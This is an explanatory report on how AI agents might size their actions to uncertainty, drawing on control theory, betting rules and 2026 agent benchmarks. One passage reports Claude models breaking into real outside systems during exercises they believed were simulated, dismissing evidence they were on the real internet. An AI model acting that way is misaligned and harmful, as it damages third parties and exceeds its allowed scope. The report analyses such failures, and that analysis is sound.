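The formula may not fit deleting data, even though an agent can delete 800 files instead of 1,000. If each unneeded file costs the same to keep and losing each important file does the same damage, the expected benefit and the expected harm both grow in proportion to the number of files deleted. If deleting one of them is worthwhile, so is deleting the rest. Keeping 200 files at random would give the important ones little protection. The agent would do better to work out which files are most likely to matter and keep those.

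An agent can migrate a shop's database in stages, but stopping partway may be the worst choice. Suppose that keeping the old database has a loss of 100 and that finishing the move has an expected loss of 25, including the risk of damaged records. If the agent stops at 80 per cent, orders may be in one database and payments in the other, so the shop can't match them. If the resulting loss is 300, the attenuated action is three times as bad as doing nothing.

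### Staging, asking and declining

An agent that can't shrink an action can still carry it out in stages, ask someone first, or decline to do it. Suppose a shop's agent has to tell 5,000 customers that their deliveries will be late, but it may have the wrong list and there is no time to find another. If nobody sends the message, the customers wait at home needlessly, which is a loss of 100. If the agent sends it to the wrong list, the right customers still wait and the wrong ones are confused, which is a loss of 400.

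The agent could email 5 per cent of the list first and watch for complaints. This limits the loss from confusion to 15 if the list is wrong, and the delay adds 2 whether or not it is. Asking the manager takes longer and adds 10, but it reveals a mistake before anyone receives a message.

| Chance that the list is wrong | Send to everyone | Send in stages | Ask first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
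| 0.5 per cent | 2 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 100 |
| 10 per cent | 40 | 13.5 | 20 | 100 |
| 60 per cent | 240 | 71 | 70 | 100 |
| 95 per cent | 380 | 111 | 105 | 100 |

With these numbers, the agent should send the message to everyone only if the chance of a mistake is below about 0.7 per cent. Staging is best from there to 53 per cent, asking from 53 to 90 per cent, and declining above 90 per cent. The exact thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but declining is rarely the best choice when someone is available to answer a question.

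Like any small trial, staging fails if the result is unclear. For example, customers emailed by mistake may delete the message without complaining, and the agent then emails the rest. Staging also doesn't help with actions whose harm comes all at once, such as publishing a password.

The case for asking is stronger when a mistake would be hard to repair. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* proposes training agents to recognise when they are uncertain, ask for help, and act cautiously until it arrives. Plaut worries more about "irreparable" errors than irreversible ones, since people can repair some damage they can't undo. The shop can apologise for an email it can't unsend, but it may have no remedy for losing the only copy of its sales records.

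To ask at the right time, an agent has to notice when it is uncertain. Plaut describes an experiment with CoinRun, a video game where the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right wall, still avoiding enemies and gaps.

The researchers then let the agent hand control to an expert for the rest of the level, and compared rules for deciding when to do so. One of the two best rules was to ask for help when the agent did not assign a high probability to any action. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at each step, so an agent that had been playing longer was more likely to have asked. Some more elaborate methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random at the start of a level.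 According to Plaut, the fixed-probability rule worked only because running to the wall does no harm in this game. An agent that was deleting the wrong files would do damage before it asked.

Asking also helps only if people read the question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which set out how the company wanted its models to behave, warned that asking for confirmation of trivial actions could lead users to approve everything automatically. If the manager approves the message without checking the list, asking adds 10 to the loss without preventing any mistakes.

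Declining is safest before the agent has started. Researchers have tested agents that are allowed to quit risky tasks, but an agent that quits halfway through a migration leaves the shop with two incomplete databases. In its 2025 rules, OpenAI addressed this by telling models to prepare for a failed plan or sudden shutdown before taking irreversible steps, for example by making a backup or doing a trial run. With a good backup, the agent can return to the old database if something goes wrong, so stopping does less harm.

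A different action can also achieve most of the same result with less risk. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails and unsubscribe from unread newsletters. OpenAI recommends that the model offer to archive the emails instead, and show the user a list of the newsletters before unsubscribing. Archiving still tidies the inbox, and the user can recover an email that turns out to matter.

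### Impact penalties and quantilizers

AI safety researchers developed other forms of restraint in the 2010s, mostly because they feared that an agent's instructions would leave out something important. In a common example, a robot breaks a vase in its way because nobody told it that the vase mattered.

In 2019, Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed *attainable utility preservation*, which penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve later. The agent considers a set of goals other than its own and compares how well it could achieve each one after an action with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty grows with the difference, whether it is a gain or a loss. A robot that breaks a vase can no longer achieve any goal that needs the vase intact, so it receives a penalty even if its own task has nothing to do with vases.

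They first tested the method in small grid worlds. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied it to SafeLife, a more complex game in which careless moves can destroy patterns that grow and spread. With just one randomly generated extra goal, the agent avoided many side effects while still completing its task.

The penalty for changing what the agent could achieve does not depend on how uncertain the agent is about its main effect, so an agent that knows exactly what its action will do still receives the full penalty. Because the method compares average prospects, an action that is equally likely to improve or worsen the prospects for another goal by 5 produces no penalty for that goal. The amount of restraint also depends on the choice of extra goals. In the heating example, a goal of keeping the office at its present temperature would produce a penalty, but a goal of making it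 as warm as possible would not.

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* in 2016 for cases where an agent's measure of success might be wrong. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action may pick a strange one that scores well only because the measure is flawed. A quantilizer starts from a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, and picks at random from a top-scoring fraction of them, such as the best tenth. If one ordinary action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer that uses the best tenth has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking a disastrous one, however well such actions score.

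Developers of language models later adopted a closely related method, *best-of-n sampling*, mainly to get better answers. The model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. This can raise the probability of any particular answer by at most a factor of n, so the method has the same kind of guarantee.

Suppose doctors prescribe every whole number of milligrams from 1 to 10 equally often, and a quantilizer picks at random from the best 30 per cent of these doses. If it scores each dose using only the estimated effect of 2 points per milligram, it picks 4, 5 or 6 milligrams, whether the standard deviation of that effect is 0 or 3. If the standard deviation is 1 and the scores include the variance that the dose adds, it picks 3, 4 or 5. The doses are lower because the scores now include Brainard's calculation. Picking at random does not itself correct for an uncertain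 effect.

These methods address a problem that attenuation does not. Brainard's formula assumes the loss function is correct and only the action's effect is uncertain. A robot that attenuated its movements perfectly could still break a vase if its loss function did not penalize breaking it.

### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. When its aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may do harm because of "mistaken beliefs, flaws in their values, or limited understanding of context". A model can't reliably correct for such errors by widening its own estimate of the spread in its actions' effects, because the same errors may affect that estimate. Human oversight is therefore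 more useful here than attenuation.

In its 2025 rules, OpenAI asked models to keep each action "proportionate to the established objectives" and to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. When a user's goals were unclear, it asked agents to "err on the side of caution" and minimise the irreversible harm that a misunderstanding might cause.

Brainard's formula doesn't support doing less when the agent is unsure what the user wants. Suppose a user asks for "enough fruit for the week", and the agent thinks 80 and 120 boxes are equally likely to be what the user means. Under squared loss, the agent should aim for 100. Uncertainty about the target is additive, so it doesn't favour a smaller order. The argument for caution has to come from costs that squared loss leaves out, such as fruit that the shop can't return. The agent also has a good reason to ask the user, because the answer would remove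 the uncertainty.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with the previous one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and lists "act with care" among the five values that now organise the document. Users can now override the principle on controlling side effects, which was previously fixed. But models must still treat side effects "as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise", even when a task looks like a simulation or a test. Mowshowitz finds it odd that this rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects are just as real.

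*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during exercises they had been told were simulations without internet access. It found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, although one recognised that its target was a real company and assumed the exercise included it.

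An agent that believes it is in a simulation may treat every outside effect as zero. The denominator in the side-effect formula then falls to 1, and the agent takes the full action.

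## Whether today's AI agents size their actions to their uncertainty

To use Brainard's formula, an agent has to know how uncertain it is and adjust the size of its action to match. Experiments in 2026 found that language-model agents are often overconfident and may act even when they can recognise that they don't know. The evidence on the size of their actions is less direct. It comes from betting, where agents choose how much to stake, and from simulated supply chains, where they choose how much to order.

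### What agents believe about their own work

Coding agents can greatly overestimate their chances of success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 100 fixes to real software projects. The fixes averaged about a hundred lines of code. One copy of a model attempted each fix, and another copy, which could read the code but not see the test results, estimated the chance of success.

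| Model | Actual success rate | Estimate before the attempt | Estimate after reading the fix | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Pro predicted almost certain success beforehand but succeeded about one time in five. Telling the second copy to look for bugs lowered the estimates, but they were still at least 20 percentage points too high.

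The estimates also did little to distinguish fixes that worked from fixes that failed. After reading one of each, the models would rate the working fix higher only 51 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Growing doubt during a task was no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through a task to 17 per cent at three quarters, but it fell slightly further on tasks that succeeded than on tasks that failed.

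A developer can correct a constant overestimate by rescaling. For GPT-5.2-Codex, rescaling cut the average gap between predicted and actual success rates from 42 percentage points to 1. But an agent that can't tell its uncertain tasks from its certain ones can only reduce all its actions by the same proportion. Suppose half of an agent's actions have a relative uncertainty of one quarter and the other half have a relative uncertainty of 1. Brainard's formula gives attenuation factors of 0.94 and 0.5. An agent that knew only the overall mix would do best with a factor of 0.65 for every action, which would make the first half of its actions too small and the second half too large.

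These estimates can't be used directly in the formula because they are chances of success, and the formula needs the spread of an effect strength. The tasks were all programming, and all three companies have since released newer models. The second copy also only reported its estimate and didn't act on it.

An agent's tools can change its confidence too. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three setups: working alone, instructed to use a tool, and trained to use the tool. They measured its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three. On one set of factual questions, confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88 per cent when the model worked alone to 95 per cent after it was trained to use web search. On another set, it rose from 86 to 97 per cent. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell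 from 97 to 87 per cent after the model was trained to use a tool that runs code.

Xuan and colleagues attribute the rise to noise in the retrieved text and the fall to the definite feedback from running code. If larger models behave the same way, an agent that looked up the returns to advertising could become surer of a wrong figure, and so scale down its actions too little. But the two tools were tested on different kinds of question, which may explain part of the difference. Even at the lowest of these figures, the model was 86 per cent sure of answers that were wrong.

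### Acting on questions that nobody can answer

An agent may also know it is uncertain and act anyway. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions with no predictable answer, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. Each model played an analyst helping a client and could give a probability, search the web, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The 40 cases stayed the same while the accompanying data varied.

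| What the model saw | Share of questions it answered |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 6.5% |
| The current price and one earlier price | 14.8% |
| A full panel of market indicators | 54.0% |
| A full panel for a different asset | 3.5% |

The panel changed what the models did but didn't make them much surer. Their stated probabilities were on average 4.7 points from 50 per cent in the first row and 7.7 points in the third.

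The 54 per cent figure overstates how reckless the models were, because Aggarwal counts even an answer of "55 per cent" as a commitment, although it comes close to admitting ignorance. If only answers at least 15 points away from 50 count, the figure for the full panel is 7.5 per cent. Still, the answers had an average squared error of 0.281, which is worse than the 0.250 from answering "50 per cent" every time.

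The models could recognise the problem when asked. When they were told to judge first whether the question had a predictable answer, they called it unpredictable 90 per cent of the time with the full panel, and then almost never answered it. This instruction cut the share of questions answered from 54 to 10 per cent, while an equally long instruction to be thorough cut it only to 48 per cent.

In a second experiment, with 24 cases, Aggarwal replaced the market data with false numbers. The models answered 37.6 per cent of the questions when given a full panel of real data, 36.8 per cent when the full panel was entirely false, and 24.5 per cent when the panel was short. Few of the models were close to these averages. Three Claude models went from answering about 1 per cent with the short panel to 40 per cent with either full panel. Three other models answered nearly every question whichever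 panel they were given, and four never answered, although one of those four mostly produced output the software couldn't read.

The results also depend on the questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 46 per cent of the questions with a real panel in this experiment but none in a similar set about cryptocurrencies, sport and weather.

The experiment measures only whether a model acts, since the action can't vary in size. A bad answer also had no consequences for the client, so a model had little reason to decline rather than honestly answer "about even". But if stated uncertainty has so little influence on whether an agent acts, a developer shouldn't assume that this uncertainty controls how much the agent does.

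### The Kelly rule

Every bet has a stake, so betting records say more about size. The usual standard for a stake is the *Kelly rule*, which John Kelly published in 1956. It gives the share of a bankroll to stake so that the bankroll grows as fast as possible over many bets:

share to stake = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the chance of winning and r is the odds, meaning the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins. The numerator is the expected profit per dollar staked, which the rule divides by r. If the expected profit is zero or negative, the stake is zero.

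Suppose a bet pays even money, so that r is 1, and wins 60 per cent of the time. The expected profit is 20 cents per dollar, and the rule stakes 20 per cent of the bankroll. A win then multiplies the bankroll by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. Because results multiply over many bets, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these multipliers. If f is the share staked, that average is

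p log(1 + rf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Setting its slope to zero gives pr/(1 + rf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), and solving for f gives the Kelly rule. The next table shows growth for the even-money bet.

| Share staked | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% |
| 40% | −0.2% |
| 60% | −8% |

Staking half the Kelly amount preserves three quarters of the growth rate, while staking twice the Kelly amount eliminates growth entirely, even though every bet is favourable.

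The rule already penalises variance much as Brainard's formula does. If a dollar staked earns μ on average with a standard deviation of σ, approximating the logarithm by a quadratic gives a best stake of μ/(μ² + σ²). This is Brainard's formula with a gap of 1, and for the even-money bet it gives exactly 20 per cent. A bet that pays 4 to 1 and wins 24 per cent of the time has the same expected profit of 20 cents per dollar, but its payoffs are more spread out, so the rule stakes only 5 per cent of the bankroll on it.

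### Two reasons to stake less

Some gamblers use *fractional Kelly*, staking only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount, such as a quarter or a half. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bill Benter, who built a computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races, used fractional Kelly to protect himself against errors in his estimates.

Suppose the even-money bet really wins 60 per cent of the time, but the gambler's method gives an estimate of 50 or 70 per cent with equal probability. A gambler who believes each estimate stakes nothing half the time and 40 per cent of the bankroll the other half, and the bankroll slowly shrinks. If the gambler halves these stakes, the bankroll grows by about 1 per cent per bet.

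On an even-money bet, halving the Kelly stake has the same effect as moving the estimated chance of winning halfway back to 50 per cent. Fractional Kelly can therefore correct a noisy estimate towards a *prior*, which is what the gambler would have believed without the estimate. Li (2026), in *The Axiomatic Trader*, derives an upper limit on the fraction for a financial trader. The limit falls as the trader fits more complicated models and tries more strategies on the same data, and it reaches one half when the data can support no more.

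Attenuation, by contrast, leaves the best estimate unchanged. Both adjustments lower a gambler's stake, so they are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite effects on a doctor's dose. Suppose a trial suggests that a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 points per milligram, and the doctor, who knows that similar drugs are weaker, corrects this to 2. The plug-in dose for lowering blood pressure by 10 points then rises from 3.3 milligrams to 5. If the corrected estimate has a standard deviation of 1, attenuation lowers the dose to 4.

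Gamblers and doctors should also respond differently when they have a good estimate of the average but are unsure of the true figure. If a coin's chance of landing heads is equally likely to be 50 or 70 per cent, the best stake on heads at even odds is 20 per cent of the bankroll. The best stake is the same for a coin known to land heads 60 per cent of the time, because expected growth at any given stake depends only on the average chance of winning. A doctor, however, should give less of a drug when its effect could be 1 or 3 than when it is known to be 2. Betting results can therefore show whether agents correct their estimates and take account of the odds, but they are a poor test of whether agents act less when they are unsure how strongly their actions work.

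### What agents stake

Grady and colleagues gave five models a bankroll and historical data for the 2023–24 season of English Premier League football, and asked them to make the bankroll grow as much as possible. Each model played through the season five times. All five models lost money on average. Average losses ranged from 8 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 90 per cent for Kimi K2.5, and 6 of the 25 runs ended with no money left.

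Nearly every model discussed the Kelly rule in its reasoning, but many didn't apply it. In 9 of the 25 runs, the agent had no principled rule for setting its stakes. In 7 runs, it wrote code for the Kelly rule but never used it. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for staking a quarter of the Kelly amount but never called it, and finished by accidentally staking 98 per cent of its remaining money on a match between Burnley and Luton.

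A few agents did hold back when their forecasts failed. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 cut its bets from 25% to 15% of the Kelly stake after a series of losses. In another, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no advantage over the bookmaker and cut its stakes to pennies. Under the Kelly rule, a bettor with no advantage stakes nothing. The agents had to place at least one bet on every matchday, so betting pennies was close to following the rule.

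These runs show that an agent can know the right rule and fail to follow it, but they don't show how much the failure cost. According to Grady and colleagues, the main problem was that the models' forecasts were worse than the bookmaker's. The odds also included a bookmaker's margin of about 5 per cent, which makes it hard for anyone to profit. A human specialist made 5 per cent over the same season, but from only 39 bets, so luck may have played a large part.

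AI agents can stake very different amounts even when their forecasts are nearly the same. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four AI assistants forecast all 104 matches before they took place. Each assistant could stake up to $100 of imaginary money on each match. All four picked the same result as most likely in 92 per cent of matches.

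| Assistant | Average stake per bet | Correlation of stake with confidence | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | $61 | 0.85 | 10.3% |
| Gemini | $84 | 0.54 | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT | $27 | 0.53 | 8.0% |
| Claude | $21 | −0.20 | −18.1% |

Gemini's average stake was four times Claude's. Part of the gap arose because Claude more often bet on draws and outsiders, but it also suggests that stake size depends on tendencies that differ between models, as well as on their probability estimates.

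The correlations are harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues call Grok's stakes "Kelly-like" because they rose with its confidence, but the Kelly rule depends on expected profit and odds. If a gambler gives a favourite a 70 per cent chance of winning and the bet pays 40 cents per dollar, the expected profit is slightly negative, so a gambler following the rule would bet nothing. The same gambler would bet about 7 per cent of the bankroll on an outsider with a 30 per cent chance that pays $3 per dollar. Following the rule could therefore mean staking more when less confident, as Claude did. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with its estimated advantage over the market.

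Claude's losses came largely from its choice of bets. It mentioned the market's odds in every forecast, but 58 per cent of its bets went against the market's favourite, and it lost 24 per cent of the money it staked on those bets. Moving its probabilities closer to the market's, which is a correction towards a prior rather than attenuation, would have removed many of them.

The task also gave the assistants little reason to stake moderate amounts. The limit was $100 for every match, regardless of earlier results, so winnings didn't compound. To maximise expected profit, an agent should have staked $100 on any bet it thought favourable and nothing on the rest. By that standard, Gemini's large stakes were more sensible than Claude's small ones. The returns come from a single tournament in which favourites won more often than their odds implied, and staking $100 on the favourite in every match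 made more money than any of the four assistants did.

In *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agents did not choose their stakes. The benchmark tested 29 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 324 Japanese horse races from early 2024. The agents forecast each race without seeing the odds. A fixed rule then bet on the horse the agent rated highest, using the Kelly formula with a limit of 1 per cent of the bankroll. Every model lost money on average, from 3 to 68 per cent of the bankroll, in a market where the operator keeps about 20 per cent of the money bet.

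The rule placed a bet only when the agent's forecast made the horse look underpriced, which tends to select races where the agent is too optimistic. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash forecast each race directly, its forecasts were too low overall. It gave its top horses an average chance of 17.9 per cent, and they won 22.1 per cent of the time. But in the races the rule chose for betting, its forecasts were far too high, averaging 17.5 per cent for top horses that won only 7.2 per cent of the time.

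Xie and colleagues recalculated the result of one model's bets with equal stakes. The loss was 55 per cent of the money staked, compared with 56 per cent under the original stakes, so they conclude that stake size did not cause the loss. But the original stakes were probably almost equal already, because the 1 per cent limit applied to 96 per cent of bets in the main set of runs. That left little variation in stake size for the test to detect.

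A separate set of runs shows more clearly that the models had lacked a good prior, which the market price gave them. When five of the models could see the odds, their forecasts moved almost all the way to the market's, and three of the five no longer found any horse worth backing. Correcting their estimates towards the market price reduced the recommended stakes to zero, and the spread of their uncertainty played no separate part.

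### Ordering stock in the beer game

An agent that manages stock has to act repeatedly, and its actions take effect late. Business schools have taught this problem since the 1960s with the *beer game*, in which four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player ships what the customer below ordered and decides how much to order from the supplier above. Unsold stock costs money, and unfilled orders usually cost more. Only the retailer sees what the public buys, the players can't talk to each other, and a shipment typically takes two weeks to arrive.

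Players often forget about the beer that is already on its way. Suppose a wholesaler is 10 crates short and orders 10 extra crates each week until the shortage ends. If the first delivery takes three weeks, the wholesaler will have ordered 30 extra crates by then. The distributor sees a surge in demand and orders even more from the factory. Orders swing more widely from one company to the next, which is called the *bullwhip effect*.

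The wholesaler's mistake is to calculate the gap without first subtracting the crates already on their way. Smaller orders would reduce the damage, but the mistake isn't a failure to attenuate. The effect strength is certain because each crate ordered eventually brings one crate, even if a supplier that has run out delivers late.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues replaced the players with AI agents and ran each version of the game 30 times under identical conditions.

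| Model | Average total cost | Highest cost in 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

On average, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33 per cent lower than those of student teams, and Qwen-3 4B's were 77 per cent lower. But the same model could do well in one run and badly in the next. Orders varied little at the retailer and much more at the distributor and factory, and the differences grew over the weeks.

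This happened even when the public bought exactly 4 units every week, so uncertain demand can't explain it. Large swings also remained when an agent chose each order by majority vote among 10 or even 100 of its own answers, so random variation in individual answers alone can't explain them either. Long and colleagues think the agents lack a stable rule for managing stock, overreact to unfilled orders, and overlook deliveries on their way.

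A fixed budget for each agent reduced costs by 41 per cent with Llama 4 Maverick, 25 per cent with GPT-5 mini and 3 per cent with Qwen-3 4B. The limit therefore helped much less with the model that already did well. It restrains an agent in the same way whether or not the agent has good reason to place a large order, so a model that performs well under it hasn't learned when to hold back. (Additional training reduced both the costs and the swings.)

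A newer test with different models, *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), found similar swings. The agents again ran four companies in a chain, but a company lost any sale it couldn't fill at once. Customers wanted about 12 units per period, give or take 3. Amar divided the variance of each company's orders by the variance of customer demand, so a retailer that passed on its customers' orders unchanged would have a ratio of 1. A textbook rule that orders up to a target stock level had a ratio of 6 to 7, while the ratios for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 Flash and GPT-6 Luna ranged from 7 to 25.

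These high ratios came largely from ordering in batches, even though there was no fixed charge per order to make batching worthwhile. In one typical game, the GPT-6 Luna retailer ordered 0, 18, 18, 18, 12, 0, 0, 24, 24, 0, 12 and 0 units. With its starting stock of 24, that comes to 150 units, close to the roughly 144 that customers would want over 12 periods. A high order variance can therefore mean poor timing instead of too large a response overall.

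Amar also found that the results further up the chain were unreliable. In a second run with the same customer demand, the ratio for one GPT-6 Luna supplier rose from 8 to 134. The retailer's ratios changed much less, so the finding that agents amplify demand at the retailer is more reliable. All three models were small, and each played only three demand sequences per condition.

Neither supply-chain experiment had the agents report how uncertain they were. An agent that ordered too much may have been overconfident, or it may have recognized its uncertainty but had no good rule for what to do.

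### The same average with a different spread

None of these studies varies the spread of an action's effect strength while holding its average fixed, so none tests directly whether agents attenuate. For the usual gap of 10 and an average effect of 2, Brainard's formula gives an action of 4.7 when the standard deviation is 0.5, 4 when it is 1, and 2.5 when it is 2. An agent that always took 4 would happen to match the formula when the standard deviation is 1, so a researcher who tested only that case could mistake the agent's fixed caution for a response to uncertainty.

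The World Cup data would allow a rough check of a related response, which is to stake less when payoffs are more spread out. A Kelly gambler would stake less on bets with the same expected profit but longer odds, because their payoffs vary more. Ding and colleagues published every probability, stake and price, but they do not report this comparison. The comparison would be imperfect, because the assistants chose which bets to place and had no bankroll to protect.

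## Training agents to scale down in proportion to uncertainty

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score called the *reward*, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Developers train both robots and language-model agents this way. An agent can learn to attenuate from rewards alone, without Brainard's formula, but only if the reward penalises overshooting.

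Suppose an agent prescribes 5 milligrams to every patient with a gap of 10 points. Half the patients respond at a rate of 1 point per milligram and half at a rate of 3, and the reward is minus the squared error. After each patient, training moves the dose in the direction that would have scored better, in proportion to the slope of the squared error. At 5 milligrams, the slope is 10 for a resistant patient, which pushes the dose up, and 30 for a sensitive one, which pushes it down, so the dose falls on average. At 4 milligrams, both slopes are 12 and the pushes cancel, so the dose settles there without the agent calculating a variance.

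### What different rewards teach

Now suppose the effect strength follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2, and the agent can choose any action up to 20. The table shows the action with the highest average reward under each of four scoring rules.

| Reward | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the squared miss | 4.71 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
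| Minus the size of the miss | 4.71 | 4.06 | 2.77 |
| 1 point for landing very close to 10 | 4.72 | 4.14 | 3.09 |
| 1 point for reaching at least 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The third rule gives no credit for a near miss, yet it still leads to attenuation, because a larger action spreads the possible outcomes more thinly and fewer of them land in any one narrow band. With a standard deviation of 1, the chance of landing in the band is proportional to

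(1/a) × exp(−(10/a − 2)²/2)

If y = 10/a, setting the slope to zero gives y² − 2y − 1 = 0. The positive solution is y = 1 + √2, so the best action is 10/2.414, or 4.14. The width of the band barely changes the best action, which is 4.13 if the agent earns the point for landing anywhere between 8 and 12.

Under the last rule, the best action is always the largest one allowed.

| Action | Chance of reaching 10 | Expected squared loss |
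|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 20 |
| 5 | 50% | 25 |
| 10 | 84% | 200 |
| 20 | 93% | 1,300 |

Greater uncertainty doesn't make this agent act less. It acts strongly enough to allow for a weak effect, and the rule doesn't penalise it for overshooting by 30.

Developers often train agents on tasks that a program marks as passed or failed, and many of these tests check whether the agent did enough but not whether it did too much. Suppose an agent has to free at least 10 gigabytes of disk space and isn't sure how much each deleted folder will free. Deleting more folders always raises its chance of passing, unless the test also checks that the files people need are still there. The problem is the missing upper limit rather than pass/fail scoring itself, since the band from 8 to 12 is also a pass/fail test.

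Rewarding only success can also distort the confidence an agent reports. Xuan and colleagues build on an earlier finding that rewarding only correct answers encourages models to guess.

### Redrawing the effect strength in training

An agent can learn attenuation only if the strength of its actions' effects varies during training. Roboticists often arrange this with *domain randomization*, in which they train a controller on many simulators with different physical properties, such as masses, so that it still works on a real robot that matches none of them exactly. A developer could do the same for an advertising agent by giving each simulated shop a different response to advertising.

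The developer has to decide how often the simulator redraws the effect strength. For example, an agent might control the temperature of a perfectly insulated room that starts 10 degrees too cold. Each unit of heating or cooling changes the temperature by either 1 or 3 degrees, with equal probability. If the simulator redraws this number at every step, the best first action is 4 units of heating, as in Brainard's formula. If the simulator draws it once per episode and the agent responds only to the current temperature, the best first action is about 4.4 units, because a room that responds weakly does so at every step and stays cold for longer.

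An agent that remembers its earlier actions can do better than the best fixed rule without memory. It starts with 4 units, sees whether the temperature rises by 4 or 12 degrees, and then closes the remaining gap exactly, so it needs caution only in the first step. Its expected loss after the start is 20, compared with 28.5 for the fixed rule. If readings are noisy, training may teach the agent to probe by starting above the plug-in action, as was best for the doctor who had to keep one dose for eleven months. A developer who wanted attenuation might mistake this for a failure of training.

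In some problems, no rule without memory works. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, with uncertain persistence instead of uncertain effect strength. A deviation grows by 10 per cent at each step and either always keeps its sign or flips it every time. Any fixed response to the current deviation fails in at least one of these cases. Subtracting 0.21 times the previous deviation works in both, because an uncorrected deviation has its original sign after two steps either way. Fujinami and colleagues study controllers that respond in a fixed way to a limited number of past observations. They note that with unlimited memory the problem becomes similar to dual control, which is generally too hard to solve exactly.

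### What control theory has proved

Engineers have proved that this kind of training can find the best rule, at least in simple systems. Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, studied repeated control with squared loss, where persistence and effect strength both take new random values at every step. They used *policy gradient*, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the rule in small steps that lower the average loss.

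Such methods can get stuck at a poor rule if no small change to it lowers the loss. Gravell and colleagues proved that this cannot happen here, because any rule where the slope is close to zero is already close to the best one. The method therefore reaches the best attenuated rule from any starting rule that keeps the average squared deviation under control. With enough simulated runs, it does so even without the system's equations or observations of the random effect strengths. The randomness slows learning, since training has to take smaller steps and use more and longer runs.

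Training with random variation also gives some protection against a fixed error. Suppose a rule halves deviations at each step on average, and keeps them under control when the remaining fraction varies with a variance of 0.24. By this result, the rule will also work if that fraction is permanently wrong by up to 0.2. The guaranteed margin grows with the variance the rule can tolerate.

But a fixed error differs from one that changes at every step. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) points out that training on noise redrawn at each step gives robustness mainly in an average sense, while domain randomization accounts for lasting differences between systems.

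The number of simulated systems matters too. An agent that trained on only three patients, who happened to respond at rates of 1, 1 and 2, would learn a dose of 6.7 milligrams. In *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis*, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) drew new systems at every training step instead of reusing a fixed set. In their experiments, this gave better controllers for the same amount of computation, and results varied less between runs. They also proved that the method converges to the controller with the best average performance.

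The proof assumes that the starting controller already stabilises every system and that the systems are almost identical. Their coefficients can differ by at most 1/50,000, and usually by much less. Patients whose responses range from 1 to 3 are far outside that limit. Training may well work for them, as it often does for robots, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### The inaction ravine

Language models have started to train on economic problems as well. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, place a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, inside six simulated economies. At each turn, the model sees the state of the economy and a measure of how economic news has changed. It then picks a policy lever, such as the interest rate, and the size and direction of the change. The simulator moves the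 economy forward and returns a reward:

reward = c × tanh(improvement) − ρ × (size of action)² − penalties

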